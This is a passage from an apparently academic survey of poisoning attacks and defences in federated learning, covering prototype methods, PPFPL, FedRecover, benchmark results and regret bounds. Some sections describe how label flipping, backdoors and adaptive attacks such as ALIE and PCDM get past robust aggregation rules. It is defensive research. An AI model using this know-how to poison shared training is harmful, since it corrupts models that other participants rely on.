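The prototypes are plain averages, so a poisoned client has as much influence as any other. Suppose four of five clients report (0, 1) for standing, and the fifth has relabelled its walking samples as standing and reports (1, 0). The average is (0.2, 0.8). A model poisoner could report (100, 0) and move the average to (20, 0.8). Wang and colleagues ask for normalised prototypes but describe no check by the server. Only clients with poor or missing data use the prototypes in training, which limits the damage.

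Averaging over all rounds protects the prototypes against late attacks but preserves the effect of early ones. If the false report of (1, 0) continues for the first 100 rounds, the first coordinate is off by 0.2 at round 100 and is still off by 0.02 at round 1,000. An attack of the same length that starts after round 1,000 moves it by only 0.018. The average also includes features from the first rounds, when the encoder had learned very little.

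If the mark is 0 but the label is false, the correction does harm. For example, if a clean walking sample with features (0.9, 0.1) is relabeled as standing, the gradient of P with respect to the features has a length of 1.51 and pulls them towards the standing prototype. The noisy sample in the earlier example received a pull of only 1.14 in the right direction. The correction would therefore push the encoder in the same direction as the flipped labels.

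The pull can also be very weak for extreme features. From a feature at (−30, −30), the two prototypes lie in almost the same direction, and the gradient's length is only 0.016. The encoder's parameters may respond more strongly to extreme readings, which would partly offset the weak pull, but the formula does not guarantee a larger correction for a larger error.

In their 2026 paper on poisoning, Wang and colleagues argue that this kind of training is vulnerable because the data are spread over many clients, arrive continuously and come in several modalities. They report that their algorithm for detecting attacks and mitigating their effects worked on UCI-HAR and USC-HAD. Both datasets contain motion-sensor recordings of human activities, so the result does not extend to images or text.

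### Replacing features

Wang and colleagues use the prototypes more directly for missing readings. If a sample has no gyroscope reading, the client gives the head the gyroscope prototype for that sample's class. In their tests, this gave higher accuracy than filling the gap with zeros, and filling with zeros gave higher accuracy than dropping incomplete samples. It is unclear how much data was missing. They define the relevant setting, 0.9 in the main test, as the share of data that is missing, but they also say accuracy rises with it because more data are available.

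A client could also treat suspicious readings as missing and replace their features. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but the four-parameter model from the section on poisoned updates shows the possible benefit. In that example, a false gyroscope reading of −3 replaced the true reading of 1. If the client discards the false reading and uses the class average, which happens to be 1, this restores the correct value.

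| Gradient of | Clean sample | False reading | Replaced by prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer encoder | −0.12 | −0.88 | −0.12 |
| Gyroscope encoder | −0.12 | 2.64 | 0 |
| Head weight on accelerometer feature | −0.12 | −0.88 | −0.12 |
| Head weight on gyroscope feature | −0.12 | 2.64 | −0.12 |

The deviations of the three blocks now total 0.12 instead of 6.28. Only the gyroscope encoder still deviates, because it learns nothing from this sample. Replacement works immediately, whereas the extra loss term takes many rounds to work.

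Replacement also depends on correct labels, because the client uses the label to choose the prototype. If the label is flipped, the client would insert the features of the wrong class. Even with correct labels, replacing many features could cause a problem, because the head might learn to predict the label from the prototype. This shortcut wouldn't work on new data, where the label needed to choose the prototype is unknown.

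### Filtering the prototypes

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *PPFPL*, designed a prototype method specifically for data poisoning. It is meant for federations of organisations such as hospitals. Each client keeps its own model and sends only its prototypes, so there is no shared model to poison. During training, the client minimises

classification loss + λ · (average over classes of 1 − cos(c, C))

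where c is its own prototype for a class and C is the global one.

The server has two protections that the method of Wang and colleagues lacks. It first removes clients whose prototypes do not all have length 1. It then averages the prototypes for each class and measures the cosine between each client's prototype and this average. Prototypes with a cosine below a threshold χ get no weight, and the others get a weight equal to their cosine.

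For example, four clients report (1, 0) and a fifth reports (−1, 0). The average is (0.6, 0), so the fifth client's cosine with the average is −1 and a threshold of 0 removes it. If the fifth client instead makes a less extreme report of (0.6, 0.8), its cosine is 0.73 and it passes. The second coordinate of the global prototype is then 0.12, compared with 0.16 for a plain average, so most of the shift remains.

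Two servers carry out these steps on encrypted prototypes, because an attack from earlier work can reconstruct training data from them. The clients' privacy depends on the servers not colluding. Encryption also changes the filter slightly. One server receives, in disguised form, the larger of each client's similarity and the threshold, and assigns zero weight to the clients with the smallest value. If every client's similarity is above the threshold, the rule as Zhang and colleagues state it still excludes the least similar client, which may be honest.

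Zhang and colleagues tested PPFPL with 20 clients, who held, on average, three of the ten classes each. Malicious clients randomly altered the inputs in their training data. The table shows the honest clients' average accuracy as a percentage.

| Dataset | Malicious clients | Plain average, any length | Average of unit-length prototypes | With filter (χ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 95.73 | 96.23 | 97.86 |
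| MNIST | 40% | 93.14 | 94.54 | 96.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 86.14 | 88.37 | 90.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40% | 85.29 | 87.62 | 90.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 80.97 | 81.66 | 83.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 78.00 | 80.74 | 83.05 |

The filter added 1.6 to 2.6 points to the unit-length average. Raising the threshold to 0.5 made little difference. Even the unprotected version lost at most three points when the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 40%, because honest clients learn mainly from their own data. For the same reason, PPFPL also stayed accurate with 60% or 80% malicious clients. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with clients that train entirely alone, so these results do not show how much the honest clients gained from cooperating.

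The weight λ controls this trade-off. With 20 or 40% malicious clients, a larger λ raised accuracy slightly, but with 60 or 80% it tended to lower accuracy. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, replacing all the global prototypes immediately changes a client's loss by at most 2λ. This limit is 0.02 for λ = 0.01 and 2 for the default λ = 1, which is close to the loss of 2.3 from guessing among ten classes.

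On Fashion-MNIST with 20% malicious clients, PPFPL was 7 points more accurate than Krum when clients had an average of three classes, but only 2 points more when they had six. The tests probably covered only the classes that each client held, since a model trained on three classes could hardly reach 91% on all ten. That would make the task easier for PPFPL's separate models than for a single shared model.

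Flipped labels could give attackers more influence within a class than their share of clients suggests. With 20 clients and three of ten classes each, about six clients hold any given class. But a client that assigns random labels can report a prototype for all ten. If six of the 20 clients did this, they would face an average of 4.2 honest clients per class and could determine the average that the filter uses as its reference. Zhang and colleagues found that flipped labels did about as much damage as altered inputs when 20% of clients were malicious. At that share, four attackers would face an average of 4.8 honest clients per class.

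All these tests used images, and the attackers did not adapt to the filter. In the method of Wang and colleagues, a multimodal server could apply the length check and the filter separately to each class and modality. This would worsen the earlier problem of scarce modalities, because even fewer clients may have both a given sensor and a given class.

### Rebuilding the model after detection

Detectors often need updates from many rounds to identify attackers, and by then the attackers may have poisoned the shared model. The server usually does not know when the attack began, so it cannot simply go back to an earlier version. It can remove the attackers and train a new model, but every remaining client then has to repeat the whole training.

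Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, reduced this work by having the server estimate most of the updates. During the original training, the server stores the shared model and every client's update from each round. After detection, it starts a new model without the attackers. In round t, it estimates the update that client i would send for the new model as

estimate = old update + H · (new model − old model)

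where H, as in FLDetector, describes how the client's gradient changes when the parameters move. For instance, if a client's gradient equals the single parameter θ, then H is 1. With an old model of 0.8, an old gradient of 0.8 and a new model of 0.3, the estimate is 0.8 + (0.3 − 0.8) = 0.3, which is exact.

For a neural network, the server approximates H from a few rounds in which it knows both the old and the new gradients. FLDetector uses one H for all clients. Cao and colleagues found that a shared H could leave the recovered model little more accurate than guessing, so they compute a separate H for each client.

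Small errors in the estimates can build up, so the server asks the clients for exact updates at certain times:

- in the first 20 rounds, to get the data for approximating H
- in every tenth round after that
- from any client whose estimated update contains an unusually large value
- in the last five rounds

In a run of 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 exact updates per client, which saves 89% of the clients' work. In one experiment, Cao and colleagues measured savings of 88.5 to 88.9% for individual clients. The saving is smaller when clients' data differ greatly, because unusually large estimates are then more common.

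This requires the server to store the clients' updates, which take up about 800 gigabytes for 100 clients, 2,000 rounds and a model with a million parameters, at 32 bits per number. The server must also have access to each client's individual update, which secure aggregation prevents. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the stored updates create a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training.

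### How close the rebuilt model comes

Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between the rebuilt model and one trained from scratch. Let M be the largest error in any estimated update, η the learning rate and μ a measure of how steeply the loss curves upwards. If both models start from the same parameters, their distance is never more than

ηM / (1 − √(1 − ημ))

which is at most 2M/μ. With M = 0.01, μ = 1 and η = 0.1, the limit is about 0.02. If the estimates are exact, the two models are identical. The proof assumes a smooth and strongly convex loss, plain averaging and the detection of every attacker. It therefore does not cover neural networks, for which the evidence is experimental.

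The experiments used two image datasets, a set of shopping records, and smartphone activity data with 30 people as clients. On MNIST, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor that worked every time, even though the server used the trimmed mean. After recovery, the backdoor worked 1% of the time and the model misclassified 7% of ordinary test images, the same as after training from scratch. Recovery from the stored updates alone, without estimates or any new work by the clients, produced models almost no better than guessing.

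Most of these attacks were model poisoning, in which the malicious clients fabricated or enlarged their updates, but in the backdoor attack on the shopping data they changed only their data and sent normal updates. In one test on the shopping data with the trimmed mean, the error rate after recovery was 13%, compared with 18% without the five exact rounds at the end. The activity data combined measurements from several phone sensors, but a single network processed them without separate encoders.

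Cao and colleagues also tested recovery with detectors that missed up to half of the attackers or wrongly removed up to half of the honest clients. FedRecover stayed about as accurate as training from scratch, except with plain averaging when the detector missed at least 40% of the attackers. Missed attackers can poison the new model by sending bad updates in the exact rounds and through their old poisoned updates, which the server uses in its estimates. The median and the trimmed mean limit both effects, which may explain why only plain averaging had this problem.

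A server with its own clean data could instead continue training the poisoned model on that data. In the MNIST tests, this took about 1,000 clean images to match FedRecover, and it worked less well when the mix of classes in those images differed from the mix in the clients' data.

Recovery is related to machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples from a model. One unlearning method trains several submodels on separate parts of the data and retrains only those trained on the unwanted examples. Cao and colleagues point out that this method would require a different training procedure and would save little retraining if the attackers were spread over many submodels.

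### Repair with streaming data

Streaming data make recovery harder. In the UCI-HAR experiments of Wang and colleagues, each sample leaves a client's working set after 25 rounds. If a device deletes its old samples, it cannot repeat its early training, so the model cannot be retrained from scratch. The stored updates still contain information from the deleted data, but any exact updates the server requests would come from current data. FedRecover's estimates and corrections would then be based on different losses, a case its theorem does not cover.

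For flipped labels, it may be enough to remove the attackers and continue training. In the experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues, recovery took at most about 100 rounds. That is less work than the 222 exact updates per client that FedRecover needs in a run of 2,000 rounds. A backdoor may last much longer, because honest clients rarely have samples with the trigger that would correct the mistake.

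## How the defences compare in tests

Many test results come from researchers testing their own defences, each with different data, attacks and numbers of malicious clients. A few studies have run many attacks and defences under the same conditions. Several well-known methods do worse in these comparisons than in the papers that introduced them, and some do worse than simply averaging the clients' updates.

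### Fifteen attacks against seventeen defences

In *SoK*, published in February 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. They trained a small network on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10. Clients took either one gradient step per round or several, and their data were split either evenly or unevenly (with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5), giving 2,040 combinations in total. In the runs with several local steps, four of the 20 clients were malicious.

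Eight of the attacks use fabricated updates to lower accuracy on all inputs. The other seven try to cause an error the attacker has chosen, and Zhang and colleagues group them as data poisoning. Only two of the seven, flipped labels and a simple backdoor, leave the training procedure unchanged. The other five also change how the client trains or what it sends, so the averages for this group don't measure defence against data poisoning alone.

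The table shows percentages averaged over all attacks of each kind, both ways of training and both ways of dividing the data. Attack success is the share of poisoned test samples on which the model makes the attacker's chosen error, so lower is better. Multi-Krum averages several updates with the best Krum scores. DnC removes updates that lie far out along the direction of greatest variation. FLAME combines clustering, clipping and added noise.

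| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Geometric median | 59.5 | 66.8 | 62.5 | 51.7 |
| Clipping to a fixed length | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
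| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10. FLTrust came closest to these values under model poisoning, but its server had clean data with the same distribution as the clients' data, and nearly half of the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded against it. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped most of those attacks, but they and four other defences did worse than the plain mean against model poisoning on MNIST. No method in the table is best in all four columns.

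Clipping helped against fabricated updates but did almost nothing against targeted attacks. This fits the earlier finding that clipping mainly removes the advantage of model poisoning over data poisoning. Lycklama and colleagues succeeded against backdoors, but they tuned the limit to each dataset or adjusted it to the clients' current updates, so the results do not conflict.

Bucketing was the least accurate defence under model poisoning, at 38.5% on MNIST and 41.1% on CIFAR-10, although it had improved every rule in the label-flipping test of Allouah and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that Krum, which combined the group averages in the benchmark, had too few inputs. Krum needs more than 2f + 2 inputs if f of them are bad. If the groups were pairs, 20 clients would give ten inputs, and four malicious clients could spoil four of them, so Krum would need at least eleven.

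Averages over attacks also depend on which attacks the researchers include. At least one of the eight model-poisoning attacks is designed to get past Krum. ALIE, which hides small changes within the normal variation of honest updates, lowered average accuracy to 57.6% on MNIST but only to 70.1% on CIFAR-10, where its standard formula gave too small a change. Sending random noise or reversing the sign of the update did far more harm on CIFAR-10, lowering accuracy to 50.3% and 54.2% respectively. A defence may therefore look strong against an elaborate attack on one dataset only because the attack was badly tuned.

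Two attacks, flipped labels and the simple backdoor, change only data. Averaged over the defences, flipped labels lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. The simple backdoor lowered accuracy less on MNIST and slightly more on CIFAR-10, but it succeeded in 73% of cases on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues also raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48% on MNIST. Under model poisoning, accuracy fell by about 35 points with Krum and 20 with FLAME, but by only about one with FLTrust and DnC. Under targeted attacks, FLAME held up best. In one test, DnC took 735 times as long as the plain mean, while the median, Krum and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long.

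### Uneven data in the benchmark

Every defence did worse on average against model poisoning when the clients' data were uneven. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each defence lost when the data went from even to uneven, with the attacks present in both cases.

| Defence | MNIST, one step | MNIST, several steps | CIFAR-10, one step | CIFAR-10, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
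| Plain mean | 24.2 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Median | 39.6 | 26.2 | 10.4 | 0.7 |
| FLTrust | 7.1 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| DnC | 29.0 | 23.1 | 22.9 | 1.1 |
| FLAME | 39.4 | 15.0 | 22.9 | 7.3 |

Uneven data causes some of this loss. With one step per round on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by an average of 12 points even without malicious clients. On MNIST the corresponding loss was only 3 points, so most of the 39 points that the median and FLAME lost there came from the attacks or the defences' response to them.

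Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data. Their results support this in the first three columns, where only FLTrust among these methods lost little accuracy, and FLTrust depends on trusted data. In the last column, which covers CIFAR-10 with several local steps, six defences kept accuracy above 70% on uneven data, while the plain mean reached 56.8%. The results don't show which column a server for motion sensors would resemble.

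### Eleven defences against generated samples

In May 2026, Sun and colleagues tested PCDM, their attack that uses diffusion-generated samples, against eleven defences. They ran eight of these, all detectors, on Fashion-MNIST against seven attacks. The detectors worked well against flipped labels, moderately against added noise and poorly against generated samples. One detector, which monitors the distribution of each client's parameters over time, did relatively well against noise and the VagueGAN attack but failed against PCDM. The attack's designers ran these tests themselves, and nobody tuned the detectors to PCDM.

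Sun and colleagues rate each detector with a score of

100 × (0.6 · share of poisoned models caught + 0.4 · share of honest models kept)

A detector that flags nobody scores 40 points, and one that flags everybody scores 60. Because a detector that is useless in practice can score 60, the two shares are more informative than the score.

The other three defences were robust aggregation rules. SignGuard filters updates by their length and the signs of their entries. LASA keeps only the largest entries of each update and then filters layer by layer, so it comes closest to testing each block separately. The table shows percentage accuracy under PCDM.

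| Rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | 30% malicious | CIFAR-100, no attack | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.25 | 84.73 | 65.99 | 63.59 | 60.73 | 55.26 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.51 | 82.79 | 52.66 | 52.38 | 51.69 | 50.68 |
| SignGuard | 89.90 | 85.32 | 63.64 | 61.73 | 60.89 | 56.83 |
| LASA | 91.95 | 85.84 | 63.96 | 63.23 | 62.79 | 61.15 |

Multi-Krum was less accurate than plain averaging at every share of malicious clients on both datasets. The attack lowered its accuracy only a little because its accuracy was already low. On CIFAR-100, Multi-Krum was 13 points less accurate than plain averaging without an attack, which is more than plain averaging lost to the attack when 30% of clients were malicious.

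Sun and colleagues overstate their CIFAR-100 result when they describe PCDM as a substantial threat to all of these rules, including LASA. With 30% malicious clients, LASA lost 2.8 points and plain averaging lost 10.7. LASA scored 2 points below plain averaging without an attack, slightly below it with 10% malicious clients, and above it with 20%. On CIFAR-10, LASA lost as much as plain averaging. Because LASA did well on only one dataset, these results are weak support for filtering by layer and weaker support for filtering by modality.

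*Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) reports that adapting attacks to the defence raised the success rate of backdoors by an average of 47% against nine robust aggregation rules.

### How many malicious clients are realistic

The lowest share of malicious clients in these two comparisons is 5%, which is 50 times the largest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning among phones. They base their argument on the cost of an attack. To fabricate updates, an attacker must either buy phones, at about $25 each, and break into their software, or rent or build a network of infected phones. The attacker must then avoid detection and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. For an app with a billion installations, buying 0.01% of the phones, or 100,000, would cost $2.5 million, and buying 25% would cost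 more than $6 billion.

An attacker with that much access could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that someone who could reach a tenth or more of the clients, such as an insider at the app's maker, would probably control the server too, which would make defences that run there useless.

The tests of these shares of malicious clients used 1,000 to 34,000 clients in total, of which the server picked 25 to 50 per round. At a share of 0.1% and 50 clients per round, a malicious client takes part in about one round in 20. With plain averaging, data poisoning at this share lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on a set of shopping records. Model poisoning at a share of 0.01% lowered accuracy to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.4% on the shopping records. With robust rules, even a 1%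 share of malicious clients lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point in most settings.

Shejwalkar and colleagues allowed a malicious client up to 100 times as much data as an average client, because more flipped labels make its update longer and more harmful. In this setting, limiting the size of each client's dataset was a highly effective defence against data poisoning, even without a robust aggregation rule.

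Zhang and colleagues correctly object that this work considered few malicious clients and so left open what larger groups can do, but this does not answer the argument that larger groups are unrealistic. They also write that the work dealt only with model poisoning, although it tested data poisoning too.

The benchmark results support part of the original claim, since flipped labels hardly lowered overall accuracy even when a fifth of the clients were malicious. But Shejwalkar and colleagues looked only at attacks on overall accuracy, and the simple backdoor in the benchmark usually succeeded while accuracy stayed high. Neither the benchmark nor the PCDM tests included a case where only 0.1% of clients were malicious, so they do not show whether such a backdoor would still succeed at that share.

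The cost argument is also weaker for small federations, because one bad client can be a large share of the total and an attacker can tamper with a sensor without breaking into any software. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professionally maintained systems make model poisoning unlikely in federations of organisations, but neither would reveal that someone has moved or covered a sensor. Attackers can also make up a large share of the clients that have a scarce modality.

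Small losses in accuracy can also matter. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves point out that a provider whose model reaches 80% instead of 85% may never notice, because it has no model trained without poisoned data for comparison.

### An online test with search results

The large comparisons use images and fixed datasets. In *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, Wang and Zuccon (2023) tested poisoning in online learning, where the data depend on what users do. Ten clients jointly trained a model that ranks search results. In each of 10,000 rounds, every client issued five queries and learned from the clicks on the results. Malicious clients clicked on irrelevant results and ignored the most relevant ones.

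The clicks were simulated, with three kinds of honest user. The most careful users clicked only on relevant results. The least careful clicked on 40% of the irrelevant results they looked at and 90% of the most relevant results. With careful users, false clicks did considerable damage only when many clients were malicious, but with less careful users it was enough for 20% of clients to be malicious. This matches the theory of robust averaging, since noisier clicks spread the honest updates further apart.

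Krum helped in most settings when at least 20% of the clients were malicious, but generally not at 10%, where the loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit. The median and the trimmed mean did not help with the least careful users when 30% or 40% of clients were malicious. Without an attack, Krum and the median produced worse rankings than plain averaging. Wang and Zuccon therefore suggest switching such defences on only after detecting an attack, if a reliable detector exists.

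False clicks also did more harm than ALIE, a model-poisoning attack, in almost every case. Model poisoning can always match data poisoning, so this result reflects the choice of ALIE as the attack. Another model-poisoning attack, tailored to each aggregation rule, did more harm than false clicks when the server used a defence.

Wang and Zuccon scored the shared model on separate test queries after every round, using the true relevance of each result. These repeated scores are closer to regret on clean data than a single final score. But Wang and Zuccon did not compare the total with that of the best fixed ranking model, and the scores do not measure the results that users saw during training.

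### What the tests do not measure

Tests with several modalities are rarer and much smaller. In the test by Badi and colleagues, clients did not average their models. The test by Wang, Zhong and colleagues was online and multimodal, but used only motion sensors.

The image benchmarks also cover only some of the ways clients differ. Zhang and colleagues note that existing defences mainly address differences in class mix and data quantity, and that researchers have hardly explored differences in features or data quality. These may be the most common differences between clients with sensor data. For example, two phones send different updates for the same activity if their gyroscopes differ, or if one is in a pocket and the other in a hand.

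Final accuracy cannot replace the missing measurements. If a defence raises accuracy by 3 points, it may have reduced the deviation in the gyroscope encoder, reduced a larger deviation in the head, or only done less harm to honest training than the method it replaced. These cases affect the regret bound differently, but the published figures do not distinguish them.

### Measuring deviation and regret together

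A simulation can measure all three quantities because the researchers have the clean data that a real server lacks. UCI-HAR, which contains recordings of 30 people, would be a suitable dataset. The experiment could train the two encoders on six people's recordings, then keep the encoders fixed and divide the other 24 people among eight clients. Each client would have about 1,030 samples and receive 20 of them per round for 1,000 rounds, starting again when it runs out. Only a single-layer head would train, with one gradient step per round, so that the loss is convex and the calculation behind the regret penalty applies.

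The two halves of the head, with 768 weights for each sensor's features, serve as the blocks. Two of the eight clients would be malicious. For each of them, the researchers keep a correct copy of every poisoned sample. In every round they record:

- **Client deviation.** They compute each malicious client's gradient twice at the same shared model, once on the poisoned samples and once on the correct copies. This gives ρ_m for each block in that round.
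- **Aggregate deviation.** They compute ε_m for each block from the server's update and the honest clients' average gradient.
- **Loss.** They compute the shared model's loss on the honest clients' new samples before the update.

After the last round, they fit one fixed head to the honest samples from all rounds, with the same limits on the weights. This head is the comparison model for regret on clean data. If the training steps also use older samples, the recorded losses must cover the same samples as the gradients. Training on only the 20 new samples is simplest.

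The stored models also show how loose the penalty is. In each block, the actual cost of the deviation in a round is

−⟨u_t − g_t, Θ_t − Θ_best⟩

where u_t is the server's update, g_t the honest average, Θ_t the shared model and Θ_best the fixed head. The bound replaces this with ε_m times the diameter of the block. If every weight lies between −1 and 1, the diameter of each half is about 55, so a deviation of 0.01 allows a penalty of 0.55 per round. The actual cost could be close to that, near zero or even negative, depending on the direction of the deviation.

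The researchers should test a plain mean, a median, one clipping limit for the whole update and a separate limit for each half against each attack: flipped labels, false gyroscope readings and generated gyroscope samples. They should also run every defence without an attack, to measure how much the defence itself harms the shared model. Different defences produce different shared models, which changes the gradients and ρ_m, so the researchers could also compare the rules on equal terms by applying all of them to the stored updates of a single run.

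The round-by-round calculation predicts a much smaller penalty for an attack in one round than for the same attack in all 1,000. Running both attacks would test this calculation against the maximum form of the bound.

If clipping each modality separately lowers ε_m in the gyroscope half more than a single limit does, and regret also falls, that would be direct evidence for treating modalities separately. If ε_m falls but regret does not, either the direction of the remaining deviation matters more than its size, or the clipped part was doing little harm.

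A second series of tests could also train the encoders, with three blocks instead of two. The regret bound would no longer apply. Researchers couldn't be sure of finding the best fixed network, but they could use the best one they find by ordinary training on all the data. The true best network cannot have a higher loss than this one, so the measured regret would be a lower limit, though the deviations would still be exact.

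## Whether the regret penalty can shrink over time

A defence can cut the regret penalty by 90% and still leave it growing in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The bound then allows the learner's average loss to stay above that of the best fixed model, however long training lasts. For the bound to be sublinear, the deviations must become smaller or rarer over time. Several online learning theorems show when this is possible, but they do not cover multimodal models.

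### The condition for sublinear regret

Let ε_{m,t} be the aggregate deviation of block m in round t. For a convex loss and one local step, the Euclidean form of the penalty adds up over the run to

Σ_t (ε_{0,t}R_0 + ε_{1,t}R_1 + … + ε_{M,t}R_M)

The diameters R_m are fixed, so the penalty is sublinear if the sum of the deviations in each block grows more slowly than T. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a deviation in a harmless direction may add no regret. The table shows four patterns for a single block.

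| Deviation in round t | Sum for T = 10,000 | Sum for T = 1,000,000 | Largest deviation times T, for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in every round | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1/√t | 199 | 1,999 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, otherwise 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in the first 50 rounds, then 0 | 50 | 50 | 1,000,000 |

Only the constant deviation fails the condition. The sum of 1/√t is at most 2√T, because each term is at most 2(√t − √(t−1)) and the intermediate terms cancel when these differences are added. In the third row, the deviation never shrinks but occurs less often over time. In the last row, the server permanently removes every attacker after 50 rounds, so the total penalty stays constant from then on.

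A bound with one maximum for the whole run uses the amounts in the last column. By that measure, the constant deviation is the best of the four, although it is the only one that makes the penalty linear. Wang and colleagues' condition for a sublinear bound is that ρ_max decreases as T grows, which would require a longer run to have smaller deviations from the first round. A defence that improves during training cannot meet this condition, because its first rounds are just as bad in a long run as in a short one. A separate limit for each round accounts for the improvement.

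### Linear regret under robust aggregation

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023) ask in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* whether robust aggregation can make regret sublinear when fewer than half of the clients are malicious and may send anything. They measure regret on the honest clients' losses, which may differ between clients and change arbitrarily between rounds. Each honest client takes one gradient step per round, and the server combines the results with a robust rule.

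Their theorem covers rules whose result is never further from the honest average than C times the distance of the furthest honest client. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum, centred clipping and FABA all have this property, although centred clipping needs a malicious share of at most 10% and FABA one below a third. Let ξ again be the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean. If the losses are smooth and curve upwards at a rate of at least μ, and the honest average gradient at the best fixed model is bounded, a learning rate of order 1/√T gives

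Reg_T ≤ (terms of order √T) + 2C²ξ²T / μ

The last term grows linearly with T. A learning rate that falls like 1/t reduces the other terms to order log T but leaves the last term unchanged, because smaller steps shrink the honest and the malicious contributions in the same proportion.

The linear term disappears if all honest clients have the same gradient (ξ = 0). Otherwise its size depends on the aggregation rule and the share of malicious clients. When that share falls from 10% to 1%, Dong and colleagues' formulas give a C² about 14 times smaller for the trimmed mean, but only about three times smaller for centred clipping. For the median, the geometric median and Krum, the derived C does not approach zero even when there are no malicious clients.

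An example with three clients shows how regret can grow linearly. The model is a single number w, and each client's loss is half the squared difference between w and its sensor reading. Client 1's reading is always 1, client 2's is always −1, and client 3 is malicious. The best model for the two honest clients is 0, with an average loss of 0.5. Suppose training starts at w = 1. Client 1 has a gradient of 0 and returns 1, while client 2 returns a slightly smaller number. If client 3 also returns 1 every round, two of the three values are always 1, so the median and the geometric median are both 1. The model stays at 1 with an average loss of 1, and regret grows by 0.5 per round.

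Dong and colleagues present this as an attack with fabricated messages, but the example also covers data poisoning, because client 3 could carry out the same attack by training correctly on a false reading of 1. With the plain mean, that false reading would move the model to 1/3, and regret would grow by only 1/18 per round. The advantage of the robust rule is that client 3 cannot do much more harm by sending an enormous number.

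### Whether any other rule could avoid it

Dong and colleagues call their linear bound tight, and their example supports this for the class of rules in the theorem. The example does not prove that every algorithm has linear regret, but a small change to it proves this for the case where the server has only the clients' messages.

Suppose clients 1 and 3 train on a reading of 1 and client 2 trains on −1, and consider two possibilities:

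- Client 3 is malicious. The honest readings are 1 and −1, the best model is 0, and a model w has a regret of w²/2 per round.
- Client 2 is malicious. The honest readings are both 1, the best model is 1, and the regret is (w − 1)²/2 per round.

The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must choose the same w. Whatever w is, the two regrets add up to at least 1/4 in every round, so at least one of them is T/8 or more over T rounds. No aggregation rule, detector or use of past updates can avoid this unless the server has other evidence about which client is honest.

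*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) proves a more general result of this kind for the final model. If honest clients have different data and some other clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee convergence to the honest clients' best model, no matter how long it runs.

Differences between clients can also reduce the share of malicious clients that a server can tolerate. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) considers honest gradients that move further apart as their average gets longer, at a rate B. It proves that no algorithm can give a useful guarantee once the malicious share reaches 1/(2 + B²), which is a half for B = 0, a third for B = 1 and a sixth for B = 2. Below this limit, there is still an error that depends on how much the clients differ.

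### Sublinear regret when clients have similar data

The outlook is better if all honest losses are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every client draws its data in every round from the same unchanging source. Dong and colleagues then measure stochastic regret, which replaces the losses of each round with the expected loss F:

S_T = E[Σ_t F(w_t)] − T · min F

They prove that robust aggregation with momentum makes this regret grow like √T or, with other settings, like log T. The proof assumes that the expected loss is smooth and strongly convex and that the gradient noise has bounded variance.

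Momentum works because i.i.d. clients differ only by chance, and these differences cancel out in a running average. A fixed amount of momentum always leaves some noise, so to obtain sublinear regret, Dong and colleagues bring β, the weight on past gradients, closer to 1 in longer runs. They also reduce the learning rate so that the model hardly moves while older gradients still count. For a strongly convex loss, the squared deviations determine the regret, so the table adds up the remaining variance over the run, starting from a variance of 1 per round.

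| Rounds T | β = 0.9: variance left | Total | β = 1 − 1/√T: variance left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.053 | 526 | 0.0050 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.053 | 52,632 | 0.0005 | 500 |

If the run is 100 times longer, the total regret penalty is 100 times larger with fixed momentum but only ten times larger with adjusted momentum.

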